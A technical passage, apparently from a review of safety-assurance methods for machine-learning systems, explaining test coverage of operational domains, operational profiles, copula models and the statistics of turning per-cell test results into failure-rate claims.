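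Ignoring the previous advisory shrinks the grid by another factor of nine. The researchers argue that this variable keeps the system's advice consistent and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. But it is one of the system's inputs, so the same encounter can produce different advice depending on the previous advisory. Tests with no previous advisory could not reveal, for example, that the system tells a pilot to descend just after telling them to climb.

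Coverage of the full grid is much lower than 2.62%. The intruder's vertical rate was always in one cell, and each of the 6,455 covered cells can contain at most nine previous advisories. The data therefore cover at most 58,095 of the full grid's 55,296,000 cells, or 0.11%.

Stefani and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that the process matters more than the numbers. The process is good because it requires developers to write down each cut and the reason for it. A reviewer can then reject one cut, such as the level intruder, without rejecting the rest. If the developers want to claim safety only for level intruders, they should put that limit in the ODD, along with a way to detect intruders that are not level.

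### Coping with many variables

VerticalCAS has only five variables. A camera-based system may have dozens, and each new variable with three values triples the number of full combinations. One solution is to require coverage of only a few variables at a time. With 12 variables of three values each, the numbers are:

| Variables taken together | Combinations to cover |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 594 |
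| 3 | 5,940 |
| 4 | 40,095 |
| 12 | 531,441 |

There are 66 ways to choose two of the 12 variables, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, for a total of 594 combinations. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of measure projection coverage, because it is computed over a few variables at a time. NIST calls combinations of t variables "t-way" combinations, so pairwise coverage is 2-way.

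Each test has a value for all 12 variables and therefore covers 66 pairs of values. Fifteen well-chosen tests, known as a covering array, are enough to cover all 594 pairs. Developers can also measure the t-way coverage of data they already have, which is more practical for road or flight recordings whose conditions they did not control.

ForMuLA suggests Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many slices as there are tests and puts exactly one test in every slice. This covers each variable's full range but can miss most pairs of slices. With two variables, ten tests would cover only 10 of the 100 pairs.

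Pairwise coverage works well when one or two conditions cause a failure, but it can miss failures that need three conditions together. Fifteen tests on 12 variables with three values each cover at most 3,300 of the 5,940 three-way combinations, and 15 of the 531,441 combinations of all 12.

The full VerticalCAS grid has only 19,280 pairs, compared with more than 55 million cells. But whether two aircraft collide depends on altitude, vertical rate and time together. The table shows three tests with a level intruder above the own aircraft, then an encounter that those tests miss. The last column gives the vertical separation at closest approach if neither aircraft changes its vertical rate.

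| Encounter | Intruder above by | Own vertical rate | Time left | Final separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 800 ft | Level | 30 s | 800 ft |
| Test 2 | 800 ft | Climbing at 1,600 ft/min | 50 s | 533 ft |
| Test 3 | 200 ft | Climbing at 1,600 ft/min | 30 s | 600 ft |
| Untested | 800 ft | Climbing at 1,600 ft/min | 30 s | 0 ft |

The three tests cover every pair of values in the fourth encounter, but only the fourth encounter leads to a collision. A developer could therefore meet the "all pairs" part of LM-16 without testing it. DM-08 calls for coverage of the whole ODD, so the applicant should find the omission, but only by checking combinations of at least three variables.

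Developers need a reason for choosing pairs, triples or larger combinations of conditions. For VerticalCAS, the equations of motion provide one. Weather and lighting have no such equations, so developers could count how many conditions combined to cause each past failure. They can also use full coverage for variables known to interact and pairwise coverage for the rest.

Measures of ordinary combinations also leave out the order of events. NIST describes event sequences as a significant factor in system failures and has developed separate measures for them. For VerticalCAS, these measures could show whether the tests include a "climb" advisory followed by "descend".

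Statistical models of which conditions tend to occur together can also reduce the work. Stefani and colleagues explain that such models do not reduce the number of cells if every cell needs a test, however unlikely it is. The models can still help developers decide which missing cells to test first, and can justify leaving out extremely unlikely cells if the certification authority agrees.

### Measuring coverage without cells

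When variables are continuous, developers can measure coverage from the positions of the test points without dividing the domain into cells. Stefani and colleagues summarise Hirschle and colleagues' comparison of three such measures.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. On a flat plot, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. It gives a clear outer boundary but does not show gaps inside. For example, if the domain covers visibilities from 50 to 1,000 m and distances from 10 to 100 m, four tests at the corners of this rectangle would give 100% coverage, even with no tests in the middle.

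The hull also becomes hard to use as the number of variables grows. A box with 12 variables has 4,096 corners, and the hull can fill the box only if there is a test at every corner. Many of those corners would be combinations of extreme values that never occur.

The second measure is the fraction of the domain filled by spheres drawn around the test points. It does detect gaps, but it depends heavily on the radius of the spheres. Suppose developers test at visibilities of 0, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 m. With a radius of 50 m, the tests cover 40% of the range from 0 to 1,000 m. With a radius of 125 m, they cover all of it. If the developers mistakenly count the parts that extend past the ends of the range, the second figure becomes 125%.

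Choosing a radius means assuming that a test result holds for all conditions within that distance of the test, so developers have to justify the radius much as they would the width of a cell. With several variables, they also have to decide how many metres of visibility count as the same distance as, say, 10 lux of illuminance.

Kernel density estimation, the third measure, spreads each point's weight smoothly over the area around it and adds up the results to show where data are plentiful and where they are sparse. Hirschle and colleagues prefer it as a more scalable way to find sparse regions. Developers still have to choose how widely to spread each point and decide what density is enough.

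The convex hull is useful mainly for detecting tests or operations outside the tested range. Density estimates are better for deciding where to collect more data. A list of cells is easier to audit than either, because a reviewer can find a cell with no tests and ask for one.

All three measures can also count impossible conditions as part of the domain. In VerticalCAS, the two rules leave an irregular region, and a convex hull around the remaining states would include many of the states the rules removed. Developers should apply any such rules before calculating coverage.

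### What a covered cell proves

In the DLR calculation, a cell is covered as soon as one recorded state falls inside it, even if the system gives the wrong advice there. A network that fails every test could therefore, in principle, have 100% coverage.

A single passed test is also weak evidence. If a network fails in 10% of the situations in a cell, it will still pass a single random test there 90% of the time. With 95% confidence, one pass shows only that the failure rate is below 95%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the developers would need 299 independent tests in the cell without a failure. For all 76,416 cells, that would be about 22.8 million tests.

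Stefani and colleagues use PIE, an older model from software engineering, to explain why a test can run without revealing a fault. In an ordinary program, a test reveals a fault only if the faulty code runs, the program enters a wrong state as a result, and that state affects the output.

Suppose the ticket machine that should stop charging people at 65 contains a rule for "over 65" instead of "65 or over". A test with age 70 runs the faulty rule but gives the right fare. Only a test with age 65 reveals the mistake. Similarly, a test image in the "fog" cell reveals a weakness in fog only if that image triggers it. Covering a cell meets the first of the three conditions but does not guarantee the other two. The researchers suggest then inserting deliberate faults to see whether the tests in each cell detect them.

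Coverage gives strong evidence of which conditions nobody has tested. An empty cell means that the developers have no direct result for those conditions, whatever the overall failure rate. This is a good reason to run more tests or to exclude those conditions from the ODD.

Covering the operating conditions also does not ensure coverage of the network's internal representation, the lists of numbers it computes from an input before producing an answer. The network can compute similar numbers for very different inputs and very different numbers for similar ones. The street art that a detector mistook for a bus may be an example. The picture could belong to a well-tested cell such as "clear day, city street" but have internal numbers closer to those of a bus than a wall. Adding test data for more cells defined by the same variables would probably not have exposed the problem. To find it, developers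 would have to examine the trained network's mistakes or its internal numbers, which is one reason the MLEAP Consortium treats the model as a second source of information about missing data.

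## Estimating how often each condition occurs in operation

Test data can cover every cell and still give the wrong failure rate. Wiesbrock's two testers both covered cats and dogs, but they measured 94% and 86% accuracy for a network that is 90.7% accurate on the real mix. If the supplier had promised 90%, one tester would have accepted the network and the other would have rejected it. Adding more pictures in the same proportions would have made each tester more confident without correcting the error.

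To estimate a detection rate in operation from the results for each cell, developers need the operational profile, which describes how often each condition occurs. A test set with equal numbers from each cell can give a misleading rate. Suppose a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in clear weather and 60% in dense fog. Testing it on equal numbers of pedestrians in each condition gives a rate of 79%. If only 1% of real encounters happen in dense fog and the rest in clear weather, the detector will find 97.6% of pedestrians in operation.

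### Counting the right events

A profile has to be based on the same events as the failure rates. If a detector's failure rate is measured per encounter with a pedestrian, the profile should give the share of those encounters that happen in each condition. Weather services record how many hours it rains, which can be a different share. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and half as many people are out walking when it does. Only 5.3% of encounters with pedestrians then happen in rain, so using the weather service's 10% would give rain almost twice the weight it should have.

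*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes two distributions that developers need to characterise. One covers all inputs a component receives and reflects its operating environment. The other covers the inputs that share a correct answer, such as all images that contain a pedestrian. To estimate how often a detector misses people, developers need to know how conditions vary among images with people. For false alarms, they need the same information about images without people.

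### Records, fleets and expert judgement

Public records are the easiest place to start. For his railway model, Wiesbrock suggests taking the yearly shares of rain and fog from weather services and the mix of line types from railway institutes. A formula can sometimes replace a table. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, so a program can calculate the share of "strong wind" and recalculate it when the threshold changes. Public records cover many years and do not depend on the system under test, but they usually describe a region rather than a route, and they list each variable separately.

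Cars already on the road can supply more specific data. *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses about 18 million reports from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars, covering two situations in which the vehicle ahead brakes. A car sends a report only if its assistance systems detect a critical situation and the customer has agreed to share data. The reports therefore show the mix of conditions among critical situations, not in all driving. To get a probability per kilometre, developers would also need to know how often critical situations occur.

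This kind of log may also contain the least data on the conditions where perception is worst, because the car sends no report when the assistance system fails to detect a critical situation.

Outside observers avoid that problem but collect far less data. *Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (Lotto, Nagler and Radic, 2022) uses drone footage of a roundabout near Aachen. The 22 recordings last 19 to 23 minutes each and total seven to eight hours. That was enough to study speed, traffic density, waiting time and the distance between cars, but the researchers say they would need more hours to include weather or visibility. The recordings also contain no accidents.

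Experts usually have to fill the remaining gaps. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In one simplified example, data from the customer fleet cover every variable except the mass of a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. The data distinguish cars (72%) from trucks (28%), so they take the masses for each type from other sources. This works if mass depends on nothing else in the model once the type is known, which is an expert's assumption.

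### Conditions that occur together

Most records give marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of one condition regardless of the others. Estimating how often a cell such as "heavy rain on a slippery road" occurs requires a joint probability. Werling and colleagues explain that multiplying the marginals is dangerous because rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so the car has less room to stop and needs more.

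Suppose it rains 10% of the time and the road is slippery 10% of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide 1% of the time. But if the road is slippery during 80% of rainy periods, they coincide 8% of the time. Assuming independence would then underestimate the frequency of the most dangerous cell, rain with a slippery road, by a factor of eight, even though both marginal probabilities are correct.

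Statisticians often model such dependence with a copula, which describes how variables move together regardless of how each one is distributed. They first replace each measurement with its rank, so a rain rate higher than 90% of all recorded rates becomes 0.9. The copula then describes which ranks tend to occur together. The Gaussian copula, a common choice, uses one correlation for each pair of variables, but it makes the link between them equally strong at high and low values.

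A vine copula is more flexible because it builds the joint distribution from separate models for pairs of variables. Some link two variables directly, and others link them for given values of the variables already connected. Each pair can have its own pattern of dependence, so heavy rain could be closely tied to poor visibility even if light rain is not. Lotto and colleagues needed six pair models for their four variables. Twelve variables would need 66, and Reichenbächer and colleagues note that large vines become hard to interpret.

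The choice of model can matter a great deal. Reichenbächer and colleagues compared a Gaussian copula with two models that combine several Gaussian components. For one of the braking situations, the distance between simulated and real data was 11.8 for the Gaussian copula, but 1.65 and 1.69 for the other models. For the other situation, the Gaussian copula's distance fell between those of the other two models. Developers should therefore compare simulated and recorded combinations before they rely on a model, especially for combinations that are rare and dangerous.

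### Building a profile for a railway

When nobody has recorded the variables together, there is nothing to fit a copula to. Wiesbrock's probabilistically extended ontologies are meant for this situation. He demonstrates them on a model of a railway for driverless trains, which developers build in four steps:

1. They list the categories. A line is urban, regional, freight or high-speed. It consists of three to seven sections, each with a class of length, a class of curvature and a direction.
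2. They give each choice a marginal probability. In the example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% are freight. Left and right curves get 50% each, because trains run both ways.
3. They describe dependencies as simple functions. Wiesbrock puts both the line types and the curvature classes in order and marks the link between them as "linear", so the further a line is towards the high-speed end, the straighter its sections tend to be. Developers can also add strict rules, such as no snow in warm weather.
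4. An algorithm completes the model. It looks for the joint distribution that keeps every marginal probability unchanged and otherwise follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible. The result is a Bayesian network, a chain of choices in which the probabilities at each step depend on earlier choices.

A program produces a test case by picking a line type, then the number of sections, then the classes for each section. It then turns the classes into exact values and draws the track.

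To illustrate the completion step, suppose a smaller, invented railway has 30% of its sections on urban lines and 70% on high-speed lines, and 20% of all sections have sharp curves. The table gives three joint distributions with these marginals.

| Assumed dependence | Urban, sharp | Urban, gentle | High-speed, sharp | High-speed, gentle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 24% | 14% | 56% |
| Linear | 20% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
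| Linear with some noise | 17% | 13% | 3% | 67% |

The noise setting allows for exceptions to the rule. Without it, the model contains no sharp curves on high-speed lines, so a tester who sampled from it would never test one. If a network missed 5% of signals in those curves, those misses would add 0.7 percentage points to its overall miss rate under independence, 0.15 points with some noise, and nothing under the strict rule. Records of line types and curves on their own are not enough to determine which row is right.

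Wiesbrock's method does make these assumptions easy to find and dispute. A railway engineer can object to the word "linear" much more easily than to a table of several thousand conditional probabilities. Wiesbrock also suggests using correlation tests to check the dependencies against real data. An operator could do this for track layouts from its own maps, but developers would probably have to collect the data first for something like pedestrians and fog.

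There is little evidence so far of how accurate such models are. The AI-LOK research project used a rudimentary railway model to generate scenes for testing an object detector, but a detailed comparison with conventional methods is still to come. The published model leaves out obvious dependencies, such as drivers slowing down as they approach a level crossing. Wiesbrock reports that even rough probabilities did better than combinatorial test selection in earlier experiments on a simple example.

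### Deriving the domain from data

Some researchers work directly from recorded data instead of using human-defined categories. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides a network's input space into small cells and estimates the probability that an input falls in each one. It then combines these probabilities with estimates of the network's robustness in each cell to calculate a probability of misclassification.

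*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that when images are partitioned into small enough cells, most cells will always be empty, because few of them correspond to a physically plausible picture. The probability assigned to an empty cell then comes from the assumptions of the statistical method rather than from observations.

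*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings to find the boundary of the domain. It treats each recorded situation as a point with one coordinate for each variable, such as altitude difference or vertical rate. Each point is the centre of a smooth function, called a kernel, which equals 1 at the point and is close to 0 far away. Where recorded points are close together, the kernels are wide enough to bridge the gaps. Isolated points get narrower kernels and so have less influence.

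To judge a new condition x, they combine the heights of all the hills at x into an affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

N is the number of recorded points, and α₁(x) is the height of the first point's hill at x. If two hills each have height 0.6 at x and the others are negligible, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A third hill of the same height raises it to 0.936.

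The condition counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some recorded points and choose a value that should wrongly exclude no more than a stated share of similar points, such as 10%. Developers can also supply points they know are outside the domain. If the affinity at one of these is too high, the algorithm keeps narrowing whichever hill contributes most until the affinity is low enough.

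Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. They spread half of their million test conditions over ranges slightly wider than those permitted and placed the other half close to recorded points. The table shows the results with a threshold set to exclude 10%.

| System | Recorded points | Share of accepted conditions truly inside | Share of inside conditions accepted |
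|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical avoidance | 622,110 | Over 99% | 59% |
| Horizontal avoidance | 385,925 | Over 99% | 46% |

The method was almost always right when it accepted a condition, whereas accepting every condition would have been right only 79% and 74% of the time. But it rejected about half of the valid conditions, far more than 10%, because the 10% rejection rate applies only to conditions distributed like the recordings. The recordings don't cover large parts of the permitted domain, and no choice of threshold can recover those parts reliably.

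The kernel method was much better than a convex hull at excluding gaps in the data. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's data, the hull still accepted 54.7% of the test points in that region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after the researchers supplied examples from the region as outside points.

The method can also be very inaccurate when data are sparse. In an artificial example with five variables and a fixed threshold, the default hill widths gave a region whose overlap with the true domain was at most 2.9% of their combined volume. Narrower hills raised the overlap to as much as 59%.

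This approach is useful for older systems whose operating conditions nobody wrote down, and for spotting combinations that experts forgot. It does not produce an operational profile, because the algorithm removes near-duplicate records before it draws the boundary, so a condition that occurred 10,000 times has the same effect as one that occurred once. Christensen and colleagues also caution that the boundary shows where data exist rather than where the system is safe. If developers derive the domain from their own test data, those data will seem to cover it well, no matter which conditions they omit.

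### Random samples or deliberate extremes

Engineers disagree about whether the operational profile should also decide which tests to run. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that it should, in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a response to a draft of the EU's AI Act. They consider the draft's phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless for test data unless someone draws the data at random, after training, from a well-defined distribution.

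Their own standard, functional trustworthiness, requires a domain defined precisely enough to sample from, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent random samples. They also reject fixed test sets for certification, because nobody could rule out that information from such a set had leaked into training.

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA bases its audits of AI systems on this standard. In *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) explain that developers must describe where the system will work, what inputs it accepts and how to draw a sample, so that an outsider could repeat the test. A typical mistake they find is that developers train and test a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intend to sell it across Europe. The failure rate from such a test may be accurate for those three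 countries, but it does not support a claim about Spain.

The opposing view is that testers must examine dangerous conditions even if they are rare, and that the true distribution of conditions is unknown and keeps changing. Some of the best arguments for this view come from advocates of statistical testing. Wiesbrock imagines a system that is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million people with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, but the system misses people with dark skin at twice that rate and 200 times as often as people with light skin.

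Testing rare combinations of conditions can also reveal effects that don't appear in ordinary ones. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with simulated measurements of how far away a sensor detects a vehicle intruding into the lane. They vary four factors between a low and a high value, including the intruder's angle (0° or 30°) and the car's own speed (8 or 17 m/s). The angle seems not to matter in 100 experiments that raise one factor at a time, but it clearly matters in 96 experiments that include all 16 combinations.

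The right answer is known because the researchers wrote the formula that generated the data. Its angle terms are −2a − 2as, where a is the angle and s is the speed, each coded as −1 for low and +1 for high. At low speed these terms sum to −2a + 2a = 0, so changing the angle has no effect. At high speed they sum to −4a, so turning the intruder from the low angle to the high one shortens the detection distance by 8 units. A random sample of traffic in which fast cars rarely meet angled intruders could easily miss this effect.

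Nessler and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They allow testers to sample critical regions more often than those regions occur in operation, if the testers adjust the performance measures and can justify the adjustment mathematically. Schweighofer and colleagues make a similar allowance, using the example of a factory where 80% of parts are blue and 20% are red. In a random sample, a fault detector could score 80% while getting every red part wrong. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, a detector that scores 80% must get at least 60% of each colour right.

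The objection that nobody knows the distribution is harder to answer. Nessler and colleagues concede that nobody can formally specify the distribution for a realistic application, so they settle for describing in words how to draw a sample. Schweighofer and colleagues add that people will interpret such a description slightly differently, and propose relying on how an average informed user would understand it. Two competent testers could still draw different samples and report different failure rates. Both papers treat changes in the distribution as a serious problem, which Nessler and colleagues call unsolved for certification.

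Results for separate conditions remain valid after some of these changes. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians normally and 20% in dense fog. If the share of encounters in dense fog rises from 1% to 3%, the overall miss rate rises from 1.19% to 1.57%. The 1% and 20% miss rates still hold as long as the situations within each cell stay similar, so the developers can update the profile without running new tests.

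The evidence developers need depends on what they want to claim. To exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, they need only show that the detector fails there, however often fog occurs. A random sample of holiday photos is enough to support the promise that an app will sort 95% of them correctly. A safety case for a car or train usually has to show both that failures are rare overall and that no foreseeable condition is unacceptably dangerous. These two claims need separate evidence, because a system with a low overall failure rate can still be dangerous in some conditions, and passing extreme tests does not show how often it will fail in service.

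Deliberate tests with known weights can support both claims for the conditions developers have listed. Developers should still add a random sample from real operation, because it can contain things nobody thought to list, such as street art that looks like a bus.

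## Turning test results per cell into a failure rate in operation

Developers can easily estimate the failure rate in operation by multiplying each cell's failure rate by the cell's probability and adding the results. It is harder to judge how far to trust the estimate, which depends on how many tests each cell received, how the developers chose those tests, and how much the failure rate varies inside the cell.

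### Predicting a robot's failures in new conditions

O'Brien and colleagues showed early on, with a simulated robot, that the sum can work. Each run lasted 100 seconds, and the robot moved five inches forward or back every second. A run was a success if the robot reached its goal without touching the obstacle, a task failure if it avoided the obstacle but did not reach the goal, and a harmful failure if it hit the obstacle. In the original 100,000 tests, the rates were 90.35% for success, 4.18% for task failure and 5.47% for harmful failure.

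The researchers cut the ranges of obstacle speed, starting time and goal distance into ten equal parts each, which made 1,000 cells with about 100 tests apiece. They then used the results to predict all three rates in four new sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal distance (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | Even spread, 0–10 | Even spread, 0–50 |
| Set 1 | Even spread, 0–10 | Even spread, 0–30 |
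| Set 2 | Even spread, 0–10 | Even spread, 30–50 |
| Set 3 | Bell curve around 3 | Even spread, 30–50 |
| Set 4 | Bell curve around 3 | Bell curve around 35 |

To check the predictions, they ran another 100,000 simulations for each set. Every prediction was within 2 percentage points of the observed rate. A 2-point error hardly matters for a success rate of 90%, but it would be more than a third of a collision rate of 5.47%.

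Sets 1 and 2 were also easy to predict. Their goal ranges end exactly on cell boundaries, and the situations inside each cell are spread as evenly as in the original tests. Only the cell weights changed, so any prediction error had to come from chance.

The bell curves did change the mix inside the cells, and the predictions were less accurate with them. One likely reason is that the researchers set any speed below zero to zero. With a mean speed of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, this left about 6.7% of the obstacles stationary. They make up about 42% of the situations in the slowest speed range, whereas the original tests had practically none.

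### A failure boundary inside a cell

Collisions began at a goal distance of 38.47 inches, in the range from 35 to 40. If they are spread evenly above that point, the collision rate is about 24% in the top 1.53 inches of the range and zero in the rest, so the average for the range is about 7.3%.

A robot that worked only with goals between 38.47 and 40 inches would collide about 3.3 times as often as that average predicts. One that worked only with goals between 35 and 38 inches would never collide, although the prediction would still be 7.3%.

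None of the four new sets of conditions exposed this weakness. Even in set 4, about 29% of the goals between 35 and 40 inches are above 38.47, close to the 31% in the original tests.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest using finer cells. One-inch ranges for the goal would confine the problem to goals between 38 and 39 inches. But there would be 5,000 cells, so the same 100,000 tests would provide only about 20 per cell.

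The researchers used the location of the boundary to cap the goal they gave the network at 37.97 inches, half an inch below the first collision. The robot could still travel past the cap and reach the original goal. In 100,000 new tests, the collision rate fell from 5.47% to 0.007%, and the success rate rose to 95.19% because the robot now tended to wait for the obstacle to pass.

### Allowing for uncertain weights and rates

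O'Brien and colleagues treat the probabilities as known and leave confidence intervals to future work. Later methods allow for uncertainty in both the probabilities and the failure rates.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the weighted sum to teams of language-model agents and groups tasks of similar difficulty into cells. It estimates the operational profile with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives each cell a range of probabilities. If m of M logged uses fall in a cell, the cell's probability lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s sets the weight of prior beliefs.

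Suppose a log of 100 encounters with pedestrians contains none in dense fog. A plain count would give dense fog a probability of zero. With s = 2, its probability ranges from 0 to 2%. If a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in dense fog and 1% otherwise, this range puts its overall miss rate between 1% and about 1.4%.

The weights can matter more than anything else in the sum. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older language model, scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions are 90% like the first test would get right answers 87.3% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix 58.8%. These mixes were illustrative, since nobody had measured what real users ask.

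*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference for the failure rates. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from one complete description of what the assessor believes before seeing the data. The conservative version considers every description that fits the few beliefs the assessor can defend, then reports the result for the one that supports the claim least. It still assumes a stable operational profile and a fixed slice of operation, so it cannot correct for changes in a cell's contents.

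### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a network fails in a proportion p of situations. It passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Developers who want 95% confidence choose n so that this probability is no more than α = 0.05:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1%, n is 2,995. A network that fails more than once in 1,000 situations has less than a 5% chance of passing that many tests without a failure. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) gives the same relation solved for the failure rate, with an upper limit of 1 − α^(1/n) after n passes and no failures.

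A plan that allows one failure needs 4,742 tests to support the same claim. The developers have to choose the plan before testing starts, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually succeed by chance. If they retrain the network after a failure, they must restart the count, because the earlier tests were of a different network.

With 50 cells, the number of tests depends on what the developers want to claim:

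| Tests without a failure | Total | Claim, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 from the whole domain | 2,995 | The overall failure rate is below 0.1% |
| 2,995 in every cell | 149,750 | Every cell is below 0.1%, if the developers claim nothing unless all 50 pass |
| 6,905 in every cell | 345,250 | Every cell that passes is below 0.1%, even if others fail |

The 2,995 tests from the whole domain have to follow the operational profile, and they provide little information about any one cell. If a cell accounts for 2% of operation, the network could fail in 5% of the situations there and still have an overall failure rate of 0.1%, provided it never failed elsewhere.

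Running the same number of tests in every cell is enough to support a claim that every cell's failure rate is at most 0.1%. If any cell's failure rate is higher, that cell has less than a 5% chance of passing, and the claim can't be made unless every cell passes.

Most developers would rather keep the cells that pass and remove the others from the operational design domain (ODD). However, any of the 50 cells could pass by luck. If the failure rate were just over 0.1% in all of them, two or three would probably still pass 2,995 tests. To hold the total risk of such false passes at 5%, developers can divide it equally among the cells by setting α to 0.001 for each, which requires 6,905 tests per cell.

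The benefit of the larger totals is that the claim still holds when the weather changes, unless the change also alters the mix of conditions inside the cells. If every cell's failure rate is below 0.1%, then so is any weighted average of those rates.

Dividing the domain is an even greater disadvantage if the aim is to show that no failures exist at all. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, consider the chance that a program contains an undetected failure. If each of 20 cells has a 0.1% chance of containing one, the chance for the whole program is nearly 2%. Bringing it back to 0.1% requires a chance of no more than about 0.005% in each cell. They call this "divide and founder". The weighted sum allows a looser limit in each cell because it averages the cells' failure rates.

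### Why the tests must be independent

All these numbers depend on test results being independent, meaning that one result does not help to predict the next. Reliability engineers usually approximate this independence by testing many copies of a product. As *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out, a computer-vision developer has only one model and varies the images instead. Independence therefore has to come from the images.

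A network that does not learn in service always gives the same answer to the same image, so repeating a test adds no evidence, and testing a nearly identical image adds very little. Suppose a team tests a detector on 3,000 video frames from 30 clips, and the detector either finds the pedestrian in every frame of a clip or misses the pedestrian in all of them. The team then has 30 independent results rather than 3,000, so if the detector finds every pedestrian, the results support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

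Developers should count whichever unit makes the results nearly independent, such as clips, drives or locations. Zhao and colleagues note that a claim of high reliability needs many such units, even if they follow the operational profile.

### Sharing a limited number of tests

The best way to share out tests depends on whether engineers want to find failures or to measure how often they occur. Software researchers have long debated whether dividing the inputs into cells helps to find failures. Take a program with 100 possible inputs, of which 8 make it fail, and a tester who can afford two tests:

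| How the tester picks the inputs | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| Both at random from all 100 | 1 − 0.92² = 15.4% |
| One from each half, with all 8 failures in one half | 8/50 = 16% |
| One from each half, with 4 failures in each | 1 − 0.92² = 15.4% |
| One from a cell with a single harmless input, one from the other 99 | 8/99 = 8.1% |

The last partition wastes a test on an input that never fails. Testing would always find a failure if the eight failing inputs had their own cell, but the tester would have to know already which inputs fail.

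*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) showed that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all the cells are the same size and get the same number of tests, as the two rows with equal halves illustrate. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) extended the result to cells of different sizes, provided that each cell's share of the tests matches its share of the inputs. Chen and Yu later proved that no other allocation guarantees this for every program. The same arithmetic works if "size" means a cell's share of real operation.

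Allocating tests in exact proportion to cell size is often impossible, because each cell must get a whole number of tests. Chen and colleagues recommend giving every cell one test, then giving each further test to the cell with the lowest ratio of tests to size. They describe proportional sampling as a conservative choice for testers who know nothing about where the failures are. In one set of experiments, the most refined version of proportional sampling was on average only about 7.5% better than random testing.

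A poor allocation can also make the confidence calculation wrong. Chen and colleagues use an argument from Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, to convert a partition test into an equivalent random one. With the cells of 1 and 99 inputs, a program with a real failure rate of 8% is as likely to pass as a program with a failure rate of 4.1% would be in two random tests. A tester who applied the zero-failure formula to the two passes would therefore be setting a limit on a failure rate about half the real one.

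Hamlet and Taylor simulated many partitions, mostly with 25 cells. In their variations on an earlier model, random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. Making the cells more uniform hardly changed this. Partition testing had a clear advantage only when it put more tests where failures were likely, so Hamlet and Taylor prefer a few cells with very high failure rates to many nearly uniform ones.

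That is good advice for finding failures, but the weighted sum still requires uniform cells. A team can look for failures where it suspects them and use each cell's proportion of operation to interpret the results, as long as it records which tests belong to which purpose.

For measuring the failure rate, developers can calculate the effect of an allocation directly. The standard error of the weighted sum, which is the typical size of its chance error, is:

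√(p₁²f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + p₂²f₂(1 − f₂)/n₂ + …)

Here n₁ is the number of tests in cell 1. Take the same detector, which misses 20% of pedestrians in dense fog and 1% elsewhere, and suppose that 1% of encounters happen in dense fog. With 10,000 tests, the developers could choose between these allocations:

| Allocation | Tests in dense fog | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, fog rate |
|---|---|---|---|
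| In proportion to operation | 100 | 0.11 points | 4.0 points |
| Most precise overall | 390 | 0.10 points | 2.0 points |
| Equal | 5,000 | 0.14 points | 0.6 points |

Moving half of the tests into fog makes the overall estimate only slightly less precise and the fog estimate seven times more precise. Extra tests in rare, dangerous cells are usually worthwhile when a safety case has to support both estimates. The developers must then report the weighted sum, not the raw miss rate.

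### Very small cells of the input space

The reliability model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Zhao, Huang and colleagues) applies the weighted sum to cells of the network's input space that are so small that all the inputs in one should have the same correct answer. The model therefore assesses whether the network keeps giving the right answer when an input changes slightly, rather than whether it works in fog.

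Their main example is a classifier for points on a square, from a challenge set by the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility. The assessment has four steps:

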